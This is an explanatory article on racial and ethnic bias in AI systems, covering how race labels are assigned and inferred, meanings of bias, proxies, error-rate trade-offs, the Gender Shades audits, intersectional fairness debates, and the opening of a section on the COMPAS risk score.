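# Racial and ethnic bias in AI systems: concepts and documented cases

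## What racial and ethnic bias in an AI system means

Racial bias in an AI system is a systematic difference in how the system treats, serves or depicts people by race or ethnicity, whether or not anyone intended it. Researchers have found it in systems ranging from short formulas that courts and banks use to rank people by risk, to face-matching software and large language models, which developers train on large amounts of text to produce and judge language. The underlying fault varies between systems. A face-matching program may make more mistakes on some faces because its developers trained it on too few of them, in which case more training photographs could help. A risk score may be about as accurate for Black people as for white people and still burden Black people more, a problem that more data of the same kind would do little to fix.

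### Race and ethnicity as categories

The sociologists Stephen Cornell and Douglas Hartmann, whose definitions the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses, define a race as a group that its members or others consider distinct because of physical characteristics they believe are shared and inherent. They define ethnicity as a sense of common ancestry based on culture, language, religion, claimed kinship or sometimes physical traits. One racial category usually includes many ethnic ones. A Black person, for example, may be Igbo, Kenyan, Haitian or African American. Outsiders typically impose race, as European colonizers did on peoples they conquered or enslaved, while individuals have more say over their ethnicity. A white American with Irish ancestors can choose how strongly to identify as Irish but has little choice about being white. Black West Indian immigrants to the United States have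 used their ethnicity to set themselves apart from African Americans, though discrimination against all Black people limits how much this helps them.

Social scientists widely regard race as a social construct, meaning that people drew the categories and could have drawn them differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers and scientists agree in rejecting the older idea that all and only the members of a race share some heritable essence that explains their behaviour. Genes vary gradually with geography, so researchers have to decide where to divide one group from another. Software that sorts human genomes into four clusters returns European, Asian, Amerindian and African groups, but when set to two clusters it returns only the African and Amerindian groups. Social boundaries also differ between countries, and a person whom Americans consider Black might not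 be considered Black in Brazil.

Some philosophers conclude that races do not exist and that people should stop using the word. Constructivists answer that the word still refers to something, because societies continue to sort people by race and this sorting changes people's resources, opportunities and well-being. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) sides with the constructivists, arguing that race is made by people and "race still has power". It criticizes much technical work on fairness for treating race as a fixed attribute of a person, which leaves the institutions that produce racial inequality out of the analysis.

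### Where racial labels come from

If people made the categories, the race column in a dataset records how someone sorted people at a certain time for a certain purpose. Official US categories also change. According to the Data Foundation's *Statistical Policy Directive No 15*, a fact sheet on US federal standards, the 1997 rules generally count people of Middle Eastern or North African descent as White and use separate questions for race and Hispanic ethnicity. The Office of Management and Budget's *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) introduced a single question on race and ethnicity and a separate Middle Eastern or North African category. Agencies have until March 2029 to switch, so until then two federal datasets can label the same person differently without either containing a mistake.

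How people are assigned to racial and ethnic categories matters as much as which categories are used. Self-report measures identity, the group a person says they belong to, and researchers usually treat it as the benchmark. But *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences*, a white paper from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, points out that people often have little incentive to give full and accurate answers.

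An observer's guess about someone's race or ethnicity measures perception. It can be the better measure when the suspected harm comes from how a police officer or a clerk sees someone, but it is a poor substitute for identity. *Simulating the impact of perception bias on social contact surveys* (2025) cites Campbell and Troyer's comparison of how participants in a US survey of adolescent health identified themselves and how their interviewers classified them. Interviewers were especially likely to misclassify people who identified as American Indian. Collections of face photographs have a related problem. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021) compared the racial categories in several such collections and found evidence that the categories rely on stereotypes and leave out people who do not fit them.

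Skin tone is a physical property, so it suits questions about cameras and images. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used it in Gender Shades, their audit of face-analysis software, because they considered race labels too unstable. However, Decker, Wegner and Leicht-Scholten note in *Challenging “Subgroup Fairness”* (2024) that skin colour may not match how people identify themselves, since identity can depend on cultural tradition and social context.

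Sometimes nobody can say how a dataset's racial labels were assigned. The best-known dataset in the field comes from Broward County, Florida, and underlies the dispute over COMPAS, a criminal risk score. Jeff Larson, one of the journalists who analysed it, told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had classified defendants by race.

Auditors who have no race data at all often infer it from names and addresses. US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race but also generally bars them from recording an applicant's race, except for mortgages. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, set out the usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is

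P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ the sum of the same product over all groups.

P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the whole group that lives in the area. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of people with a surname are Black and 40% are white, and that 10 in 10,000 Black Americans and 2 in 10,000 white Americans live in an area. The products are 0.6 × 10 = 6 and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the estimated probability that a resident with that surname is Black rises from 60% to 6 ÷ 6.8, or 88%. The method measures how typical a name and address are of a group. It assumes that surname and area are unrelated within each group, which is false wherever relatives live near one another.

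Errors in inferred race distort the gaps that an audit is meant to find. Suppose an insurer charges Black customers $120 on average and white customers $100. If a fifth of the people the method labels Black are really white, and a twentieth of those it labels white are really Black, the averages become $116 and $101, and the $20 gap looks like $15. This example assumes that the errors are unrelated to price, but in practice they are related. The method tends to miss Black people who live in mostly white areas. If premiums are lower there, the Black people it correctly identifies will pay more on average than Black customers as a whole, which exaggerates the gap. Xin and colleagues linked self-reported race in North Carolina voter records to car insurance premiums by ZIP code, and found that inferred race can shrink or inflate a disparity.

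The surname figures typically come from the census. The Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), a proposed rule, would restrict the census's demographic questions and, according to NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026), remove the one about race. Auditors would then have to rely on increasingly old surname tables.

### Error, unequal outcome and discrimination

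People also mean different things by "bias". Statisticians use it to mean systematic error, a consistent gap between a model's output and the truth. *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* (Emory and Grossman, 2026) gives the example of a tool that predicts lawsuit outcomes from cases in a few jurisdictions and then misjudges cases elsewhere. In public debate, the word often means an unequal outcome, whatever the cause, such as a higher refusal rate for Black applicants. Lawyers use it to mean discrimination on a protected ground, meaning a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law restricts unequal treatment.

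Discrimination takes two main forms in law. Disparate treatment, called direct discrimination in Europe, means treating a person differently because of a protected ground. Disparate impact, called indirect discrimination in Europe, means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification.

A system can be biased in one of these senses and not in another. A lender that charged Black borrowers more because race improved its forecasts might make no statistical error, but this would still be disparate treatment. Emory and Grossman therefore go too far when they write that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias. Conversely, an unequal outcome can be lawful. A hospital that hires only licensed nurses may hire from racial groups at unequal rates, but the job requires the licence. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the US Equal Employment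 Opportunity Commission (EEOC), argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the central legal question about AI in hiring is also whether a screening device measures what the job requires.

US federal agencies are dropping disparate impact as a test of discrimination. The Department of Justice (2025) removed it from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers federally funded programmes. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports that the federal consumer finance regulator dropped it for lending in April 2026. HR Dive reports a Justice Department opinion that the EEOC's own disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. Congress has not repealed the Civil Rights Act's employment provisions, on which Burrows bases her argument. The change matters for AI because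 claimants have little evidence of intent when nobody designed the model to disadvantage anyone.

### From the choice of goal to the final decision

Bano and Zowghi (2026) stress that people make most of the decisions behind a biased output well before the system produces it. The example of a hypothetical bank building a model to screen loan applicants shows when people make these decisions.

A bank building a model to assess loan applicants first chooses what to predict, such as repayment or profit. If Black applicants have less wealth on average and so ask for smaller loans, a model that predicts profit will rank them lower even if they repay just as reliably. The bank then trains the model on records of past borrowers. A bank with few branches in Black neighbourhoods has few Black borrowers on file, so its predictions for new ones will be less accurate. It also has no repayment records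 for applicants it turned away.

Each past borrower needs a label, either "defaulted" or "repaid". Suppose the bank labels borrowers "defaulted" if its staff sent them to a debt collector, and the staff more often gave white customers an extra month to pay. The label then reflects the staff's leniency as well as the borrower's behaviour. Researchers call this label bias, the error that arises when a model is trained to predict a convenient measure that differs from the real goal more for some racial groups than for others. The bank must also choose input features, the facts about each applicant that the model uses, and some of these, such as postcode, correlate with race.

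The finished model gives each applicant a risk score, and the bank sets a threshold above which the system recommends refusal. If many members of one group score close to the threshold, a small shift in it changes many of their outcomes. Loan officers may then overrule the recommendation for customers they know and follow it for strangers, which can introduce a racial difference that the score did not have. More data on Black borrowers would improve the rough forecasts, but it would not change the choice of profit as the goal, the collectors' records or the officers' habits.

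### Why deleting the race column is not enough

Withholding race from a model does not prevent bias, because other data, such as names, postcodes and dialect, correlate with race and can act as proxies for it. For example, if 80 of 100 Black applicants and 20 of 100 white applicants live in the north of a segregated town, a rule that refuses everyone from the north refuses four times as many Black applicants as white ones without using race. Surname geocoding, the auditors' method, works only because names and addresses reveal so much about race, and a model with dozens of inputs can learn the same pattern without being designed to.

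Deleting every proxy for race is rarely practical. Income, for example, correlates with race in the United States but also affects whether someone can repay a loan. A company that holds no race data also cannot easily check its own results for racial bias. The Partnership on AI found that corporate lawyers often advise against collecting such data, partly because evidence of discrimination creates legal liability for a firm that has no plan to fix it.

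*Racial categories in machine learning* (2018), by Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes, describes a dilemma in which a system entrenches a classification that was unequal from the start if it uses racial categories, and reproduces the inequality around it if it ignores them. Benthall and Haynes propose that software instead find "race-like" groups from patterns of segregation and use those in place of race. Hanna and colleagues object that segregation in housing is a poor guide to how race works in other settings, such as the criminal courts, and that people will read the new groups as races anyway, much as customers of genetic testing companies read ancestry results as race. The objection seems right for audits, because a regulator can't check whether Black applicants fare worse without knowing which applicants are Black.

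### Counting errors

Once people have labels, one can count a system's mistakes in each group. The table covers 200 invented borrowers. A flag means the model expected a default. The bank lent to everyone, flagged or not, so the true outcomes are known.

| | Group A (100 people) | Group B (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulted, flagged | 45 | 12 |
| Defaulted, not flagged | 5 | 8 |
| Repaid, flagged | 15 | 4 |
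| Repaid, not flagged | 35 | 76 |
| False positive rate | 15 of 50 = 30% | 4 of 80 = 5% |
| False negative rate | 5 of 50 = 10% | 8 of 20 = 40% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 45 of 60 = 75% | 12 of 16 = 75% |

The false positive rate is the share of non-defaulters whom the system flagged, and the false negative rate is the share of defaulters it missed. The share of correct flags is the number of flagged people who defaulted divided by the total number flagged.

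The bank could point out that a flag means the same thing in both groups, since three in four flagged people default in each. A reliable borrower in group A could also point out that she was six times as likely to be flagged as a reliable borrower in group B. The groups have different base rates (the share of people for whom the predicted outcome occurs), 50% in group A and 20% in group B. When base rates differ, an imperfect system cannot equalize all three measures, and this conflict is at the centre of the COMPAS dispute. Which measure matters most depends on what a flag leads to. False positives cause the harm if flagged people are refused, but if they are offered help, false negatives do, because the people the system misses go without it.

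### Harms of allocation and of representation

A harm of allocation occurs when someone fails to get a job, credit, medical care or another good. A harm of representation lies in how a system portrays a group, for instance through a stereotype, and it can occur when nobody is applying for anything. One system can cause both kinds of harm. In a 2025 experiment, Bano and Zowghi had GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI has since retired, and Microsoft Copilot assess 300 candidate profiles for software engineering jobs and then draw the preferred candidates. Both favoured male profiles, which in real recruitment would affect who gets hired. The pictures also tended to show younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned engineers.

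Tests for one kind of harm can miss the other. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) observe in *AgentFairBench* that most fairness tests for language models grade what a model writes about groups, although companies increasingly use such models to screen applicants or recommend credit. They suggest that a model could give even-handed answers and still make uneven decisions, though their experiments did not show the pattern they had predicted.

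### Two kinds of evidence

Much of the evidence on allocation compares approval rates, error rates or prices across racial groups, among people a system has actually judged. The four-fifths rule in US hiring, for example, compares groups' selection rates. Such comparisons capture the whole effect of a system, including what enters through proxies, but they do not by themselves show the cause of a gap, which might be the model or differences between the applicants. Analysts often adjust for such differences, but adjusting for postcode hides any disadvantage that works through postcode. The outcome data may also be incomplete, as when a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

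A matched-pair audit gives a system two inputs that differ only in a racial cue and compares the outputs. The method comes from field experiments in which researchers sent employers equivalent résumés under different names. Morla and colleagues used six versions of each profile instead of two, with names that suggest a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman, and collected 7,909 decisions on hiring, lending and medical triage from four language models. Because everything else in a profile stays the same, a consistent difference in the decisions must come from the name.

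Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the researchers had to account for chance variation. In an early draft, they compared the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores with the gap between two runs of an identical profile. The ratio was about 2.4, which they took for substantial bias. But six random numbers tend to spread more widely than two. For draws from a bell curve, the average range is about 2.53 standard deviations with six draws and 1.13 with two, so the ratio would be about 2.25 even without bias. After the correction, a small effect remained in some of the hiring tests, where names that suggest white men scored lowest. The researchers do not generalize from it.

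Names also convey social class and familiarity, so an audit by name measures the response to all of these signals together. Short artificial profiles are another weakness. Morla and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and Marks in which instructions against bias reduced hiring disparities in bare test cases but stopped working once the prompts contained realistic detail. Holding everything but the cue constant is the audit's main strength, but it also removes the differences in address, schooling and work history through which a neutral rule causes harm. An auditor who changed only the names on applications in the segregated town would find no bias in the rule that refused everyone from the north.

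## Race and gender studied together: the Gender Shades audit and intersectionality

An employer can exclude Black women while hiring Black men and white women. US courts faced this problem decades before AI researchers did. *A Feminist Account of Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness* (Mirsch, Wegner and colleagues, 2025) describes *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, in which five Black women alleged that the company had hired no Black women before 1964, although it employed white women and Black men. The court found neither race discrimination nor sex discrimination, and it did not allow the women to combine the two claims.

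The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw coined the term "intersectionality" in 1989, in a critique of how courts handled Black women's discrimination claims. She argued that courts did not count the harm as sex or race discrimination because white women and Black men had not suffered it, yet also refused to treat Black women as a protected group of their own. In AI research, "intersectional" usually describes people who belong to two or more groups, such as Black women, whose treatment may not be predictable from how women or Black people are treated overall.

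### The Gender Shades audit

The study that brought this idea into AI research began when the researcher Joy Buolamwini tested several companies' face-analysis software on her own portrait, according to the project's MIT Media Lab web page, *Gender Shades*. Some products did not detect her face, and others labelled it male.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products that label a face male or female, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Existing photo collections contained too few darker-skinned women for a fair comparison. For example, darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government benchmark. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in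 parliament and with populations near either end of the range of skin tones. The new set was 21.3% darker-skinned women, 25.0% darker-skinned men, 23.3% lighter-skinned women and 30.3% lighter-skinned men.

A dermatologist rated each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge skin cancer risk and runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). The study grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, partly because a label based on a photograph can easily be off by one type. The scale is coarse at the dark end, since three of its six types can apply to people perceived as white. The researchers labeled gender using names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance.

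The table gives the percentage of faces that each product misclassified.

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |

(The paper calls these figures one minus the positive predictive value, which is a different quantity. But it also reports that darker-skinned women accounted for 61% to 72% of all errors, and that is only possible if the figures are plain shares of faces misclassified.)

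Results by gender alone would have hidden most of this. Microsoft's product misclassified 10.7% of women overall, but 1.7% of lighter-skinned women and 20.8% of darker-skinned women. Darker-skinned women also had higher error rates than the separate gaps for gender and skin type would produce if added together. With IBM's product, the error rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for lighter-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men, and 11.7 points higher for darker-skinned men. Adding both gaps to the rate for lighter-skinned men gives about 19% for darker-skinned women, but their actual rate was 34.7%. For Face++, the same calculation gives about 6%, but the actual rate was 34.5%.

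Part of this excess may come from the task itself. A gender classifier has only two possible answers, so a product that tends to answer "male" when the evidence is weak will misclassify more women and fewer men. Face++ misclassified a third of darker-skinned women and almost no darker-skinned men, as it would if it had this tendency on darker faces. The tendency can't fully explain the results for Microsoft and IBM, whose products also did worse on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men. Outsiders could not test the explanation by moving the cut-off between the two answers, because the vendors had fixed it.

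Photo quality was another possible cause of the high error rates, because the European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose 437 members of parliament included both lighter- and darker-skinned people photographed in a consistent way. The products still misclassified between 23.8% and 36.0% of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned women. This subset included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so their zero error rate is less certain. But it included about 154 darker-skinned women, enough to show that poor photographs from the other African parliaments did not cause the high error rates.

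### What the audit did not test

None of the three products was identifying people, which is a separate task and the one that matters when police search for a suspect. Whether race or gender has the larger effect on errors can also differ between the two tasks. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports tests of how well eight models that process both images and text judge whether two photographs show the same person. Ethnicity affected the rate of false matches more than gender did.

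The audit did not measure race either, so a light-skinned Black politician would count as "lighter" in the table. Many later papers nevertheless describe the four groups as Black and white women and men. Skin tone may not be the main cause of the errors. *Analyzing the Impact of Gender Misclassification on Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) cites follow-up experiments by Muthukumar and colleagues, which raise the possibility that broader differences in ethnicity matter more than skin type alone. Buolamwini and Gebru had similarly suggested that darker skin may go together with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training photographs.

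### The vendors' responses and later tests

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, about two months before publication. IBM released a new version after 66 days; Microsoft and Face++ took about six months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on the same faces in August 2018. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft, from 34.5% to about 4% at Face++ and from 34.7% to 17.0% at IBM.

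The re-audit also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, while neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men. This suggests that public naming pushed the first three companies to act, but nobody had measured Amazon's or Kairos's earlier performance, so they may have been improving too. Amazon disputed the result. VentureBeat reported that the company had found "no difference" in accuracy between ethnicities in internal tests of an updated version, which does not contradict a finding about the older one. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, far below the 17.0% in the re-audit, because it counted only answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence.

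Better results on the 1,270 portraits used in Gender Shades do not necessarily carry over to other photographs. In *Breaking the Global North Stereotype*, Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues (2024) tested Microsoft, Amazon and Face++ on photographs of 6,579 professional cricketers. They compared players from Australia, New Zealand, England and South Africa, which they called the "Global North", with players from India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and the West Indies. Error rates for women were 3.7% in the first group and 11.7% in the second at Microsoft, 4.6% and 17.9% at Amazon, and 10.3% and 38.8% at Face++. No product misclassified more than 1.2% of the men in either group.

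These groups are regions, and the researchers did not label anyone's skin tone, so the results do not directly continue the earlier series. The type of photograph also matters. On a collection of standardized portraits of Indian faces, Microsoft's product made no errors and Face++ had an error rate of about 7%. Still, the cricketers' results give good reason to doubt that the re-audit's low error rates hold for other photographs.

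Jaiswal and colleagues also tried to improve DeepFace, an open-source program that correctly classified only 30% of the women from the second group in a test set of 480 faces. After they trained it further on 16 photographs, one man and one woman from each country, it classified 89% of the women correctly. Its accuracy on men from the same countries fell from 100% to 91%. A small amount of suitable data therefore helped a great deal, but some of the gain came from the program answering "woman" more often.

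More recent tests still find the pattern in some software. Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, generated faces with the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 from prompts that named only a race and a gender. Two free classifiers, InsightFace and DeepFace, gave the intended answer for 58.5% of the Black women, compared with 50% for guessing. A third, FairFace, scored at least 95.5% for women of every race in the study. Answers were scored against the gender in the prompt, so a badly drawn face also counts as a classifier's error, but FairFace's score suggests that most of the faces were recognizable. A photo collection also called FairFace is balanced across seven racial groups, which is still unusual. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) examined several widely used face collections with an automatic skin-tone classifier and found few people in the darker half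 of a ten-tone scale in any of them.

*Fairness through Feedback* (2025) cites a test by Scheuerman and colleagues in which commercial gender classification services did worse on transgender people than on others. They could not classify non-binary people at all because the software had no label for them, a problem that retraining would not fix. Some vendors have stopped offering gender classification, and IBM left the face-recognition market in 2020. Withdrawing these products also removes their errors.

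### Even by race, even by gender

In Gender Shades, separate comparisons by gender and by skin tone would at least have revealed that something was wrong. In other cases, separate comparisons can miss the problem entirely, as the following table of 280 invented loan applicants shows.

| Group | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Black men | 80 | 40 | 50% |
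| White women | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| White men | 100 | 32 | 32% |
| All Black applicants | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All white applicants | 180 | 72 | 40% |
| All women | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All men | 180 | 72 | 40% |

An auditor who compared Black applicants with white applicants, or women with men, would find identical approval rates, even though the bank refused every Black woman. The bank could defend itself by pointing to the Black men and white women it approved, the same kind of defence that succeeded in *DeGraffenreid*.

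The computer scientist Michael Kearns and colleagues named this "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to produce a desired result. In their example, a system approves all Black men and all white women and nobody else. When the four groups are equal in size, a system that refuses every Black woman can have equal approval rates by race and by gender only if it also refuses every white man, which somebody would probably notice. When Black women are a small share of the applicants, as in the table, approvals of Black men and white women can offset the refusals of Black women much less conspicuously.

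Kearns and colleagues proposed extending fairness tests to subgroups, which is called subgroup fairness. The auditor chooses a statistic, such as the approval rate or the false positive rate, and requires it to be roughly equal for every combination of characteristics. Foulds and colleagues similarly extended the four-fifths rule from US hiring, under which no group's selection rate should be less than 80% of the highest group's. In the table, the highest rate is 50%, so the cut-off is 40%. Black women and white men both fall below it.

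### More groups, smaller samples

The number of subgroups doubles with each two-valued characteristic added, so two characteristics give four subgroups and ten give 1,024. Many characteristics have more than two values. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 consenting people from 81 countries and areas, which Sony AI assembled to test image software for bias. When the researchers sorted the photographs by age group, pronouns, region of ancestry and skin tone, they got 1,234 groups. The largest had 1,129 images, but the median group had nine.

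Nine images are too few to estimate an error rate reliably. If a program misclassifies one face in five, the chance that it makes no errors on nine faces is 0.8⁹, or about 13%, so a group it serves badly can look fine. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. An auditor who tests each of 1,234 groups at the usual 5% significance level should expect about 60 of them even if the program treats everyone alike. To guard against both problems, Xiang and colleagues compared only groups with at least ten people and divided the 5% by the number of comparisons, so that each difference had to pass a much stricter test.

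The remedy leaves out the smallest groups. According to Mirsch and colleagues, critics of subgroup fairness object that the people missing from the data are often those who are treated worst. Kearns and colleagues acknowledged that a developer who forces a model to be fair to every conceivable subgroup may fit it to chance patterns in the sample, and it will then perform worse on new people. Mirsch and colleagues also cite a comparison of eleven methods for making models fairer, in which gains for the targeted groups sometimes left other groups worse off.

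Even so, comparing narrower groups can reveal gaps that broad categories hide. Xiang and colleagues found the largest performance gaps between groups defined by several characteristics at once. Across all tasks, people with darker skin and African ancestry were more often in the groups that models served worst, but individual programs showed different patterns. RetinaFace, a program that finds faces in pictures, did best on people with Asian ancestry, the lightest skin type and she/her pronouns. MTCNN, another such program, did best on people with African ancestry, light skin and she/her pronouns, and worst on a group of men with European ancestry. Auditors therefore can't assume from Gender Shades that darker-skinned women always fare worst.

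### Does subgroup fairness miss the point?

Crenshaw was writing about how institutions treat Black women, and some scholars argue that AI researchers use her vocabulary without addressing that subject. Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, argues that subgroup fairness looks at the intersection of categories, such as race and gender, while intersectionality is mainly about the intersection of racism and sexism. She cites the Combahee River Collective, whose 1977 statement described racial, sexual and class oppression as "interlocking". On this view, Black women are disadvantaged because of how societies treat people with that combination of identities, and a table of error rates does not show this.

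Gender Shades is one of Kong's examples. If face-analysis software fails on Black women because the training photographs include few of them, one still has to ask why there are so few. Kong suggests that the people who collect photographs may think of white men as typical humans, and that technology companies employ few Black women who might notice the gap. Adding photographs would then fix the shortage but not its cause. She offers the point about collectors as a possibility, without evidence. Buolamwini and Gebru describe a more mechanical cause, in which developers gather pictures with face-detection software and any faces it misses never enter the collection. Kong's question then becomes why the software missed those faces.

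Her other two objections concern the method itself. First, an auditor must either keep splitting groups endlessly or stop at some point, and wherever the auditor stops, gerrymandering can start again in the subgroups left out. Second, equal rates are only one part of fairness. Mirsch and colleagues give the example of two people whom a bank wrongly refuses a loan. The refusal may be an inconvenience for a well-off applicant, but it can be devastating for someone who already faces several disadvantages. Comparing error rates counts both refusals equally.

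In *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (2023), Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues examined how common the narrow reading is by reviewing 30 AI fairness papers that cite work on intersectionality. They checked whether each paper dealt with six themes, including social context and power. Most of the papers reduced intersectionality to fairness statistics for subgroups. Those that mentioned power mostly meant power within AI development, such as who designs a system, and seldom looked at the surrounding society. The 30 papers came from a single Google Scholar search, and 19 of them were reviewed by fewer than the full panel of three readers, so the result describes a tendency rather than the exact state of the field.

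The criticism is right about what subgroup statistics leave out, but that is not a reason to stop collecting them. The plaintiffs in *DeGraffenreid* had a count of Black women, but the court would not consider it. Without such a count, the bank in the table could keep refusing Black women and still pass every audit. Ovalle and colleagues say they do not reject subgroup fairness outright. It is harder to decide what developers should do in addition to counting.

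*Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame* (Vethman, Smit and colleagues, 2025), presented at FAccT, a leading conference on fairness in computing, groups 206 recommendations from 63 earlier papers under five headings. It recommends that developers work with people from other disciplines and reflect on how their own position shapes their choices. It also recommends that they involve affected communities and give them a share of ownership in the project, examine power relations and social context, and question how their data and metrics frame the problem. For a gender classifier, developers would ask who will use it and whether people can contest a wrong label, as well as whether its errors are equal across groups. Mirsch and colleagues add that the right decision is sometimes not to deploy a system at all.

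Vethman and colleagues discussed their recommendations with 27 participants in a workshop at a Dutch research institute and also ran a survey. The participants, who work on AI projects, found the recommendations useful for explaining to colleagues why intersectionality matters. They also named obstacles, such as excessive faith in technical solutions and fear of not knowing enough about the subject. Nobody has yet shown that following the recommendations makes a system fairer.

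### Race and gender are not equally easy to measure

Studying race and gender together exposes harms like those in *DeGraffenreid*, but methods that work for gender often don't work for race. English pronouns mark gender, so a researcher can test a language model for gender bias by changing only "he" to "she" in a sentence. Researchers testing for racial bias use proxies such as names or dialect, because pronouns don't mark race. Many organizations also routinely record people's sex, whereas auditors often have to infer race.

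This difference may help explain why gender has received more attention. *WEIRD Audits?* (2024), a review of audits of online platforms, counted 46 studies that looked at characteristics such as gender, race or age. Of these, 38 covered gender, and 12 of the 38 looked at no other group characteristic. The convenience of studying gender has a drawback, since 32 of the 38 studies treated it as having only two values.

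The race people report can depend on why they are asked. *UFPR-PEs* (2026) presents a face-recognition benchmark built from videos of Brazilian politicians, with the race or colour each politician declared in official records. It cautions that electoral quotas and public funding may affect what politicians declare. Xiang and colleagues needed labels that would work in many countries, so they asked people for their ancestry, because racial categories vary by country. For gender, they asked for pronouns, which people usually share more openly than their gender identity. They also found that skin tone is a poor substitute for ancestry, and that performance gaps were much larger between groups defined by both skin tone and ancestry than between groups defined by only one.

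Models can also differ in which gender they classify more accurately. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a new type of model that handles images and text. One, MMaDA-MixCoT, correctly classified 92% of men and 69% of women, while two others were more accurate on women by 10 and 13 percentage points.

Collecting more photographs of the disadvantaged group may also be a poor way to fix a gap in accuracy. Xiang and colleagues found that three face-matching programs were less accurate for people with she/her pronouns, and traced the difference to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group. They recommend making the software handle changes in hairstyle better. They warn that collecting more pictures of particular groups can add to the excessive scrutiny that some marginalized people already face.

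## Criminal risk scores: COMPAS in Broward County

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial program that scores people in the criminal justice system on how likely they are to offend again. The company Northpointe, since renamed Equivant, designed it to help prison and probation staff plan supervision and treatment. *Machine Bias* (2016), an investigation by Angwin, Larson and colleagues for the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people. Northpointe and several outside researchers disagreed, and the dispute was mainly about what makes a score fair.

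### The scores and how courts use them

The program uses the answers to 137 questions, which defendants give or staff fill in from criminal records. None of the questions is about race. Northpointe told ProPublica that its formula includes education and whether a defendant has a job, but it kept the exact calculation secret. Scores run from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. They rank a person against a reference group, so a score of 8 does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending.

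In Broward County, Florida, officials used the scores mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. Wisconsin's corrections department adopted COMPAS in 2012, and judges there began to see the scores in presentence reports. Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, was rated high risk on every scale in his report. The judge mentioned the score when he refused probation, and Loomis appealed.

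In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges may consider COMPAS scores but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Presentence reports that include COMPAS scores must also warn judges that some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk. The same ruling makes the limits on using scores less clear by letting judges use a low score to keep someone out of prison. The limits are also hard to enforce, because nobody can check the trial judge's statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

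### ProPublica's analysis

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. It calculated error rates for 7,214 people with two years of follow-up. A person counted as reoffending if police arrested and jailed them for a new offence within two years. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date did not count. ProPublica treated both medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending.

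| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (share rearrested) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of medium or high scores followed by rearrest | 63% | 59% |

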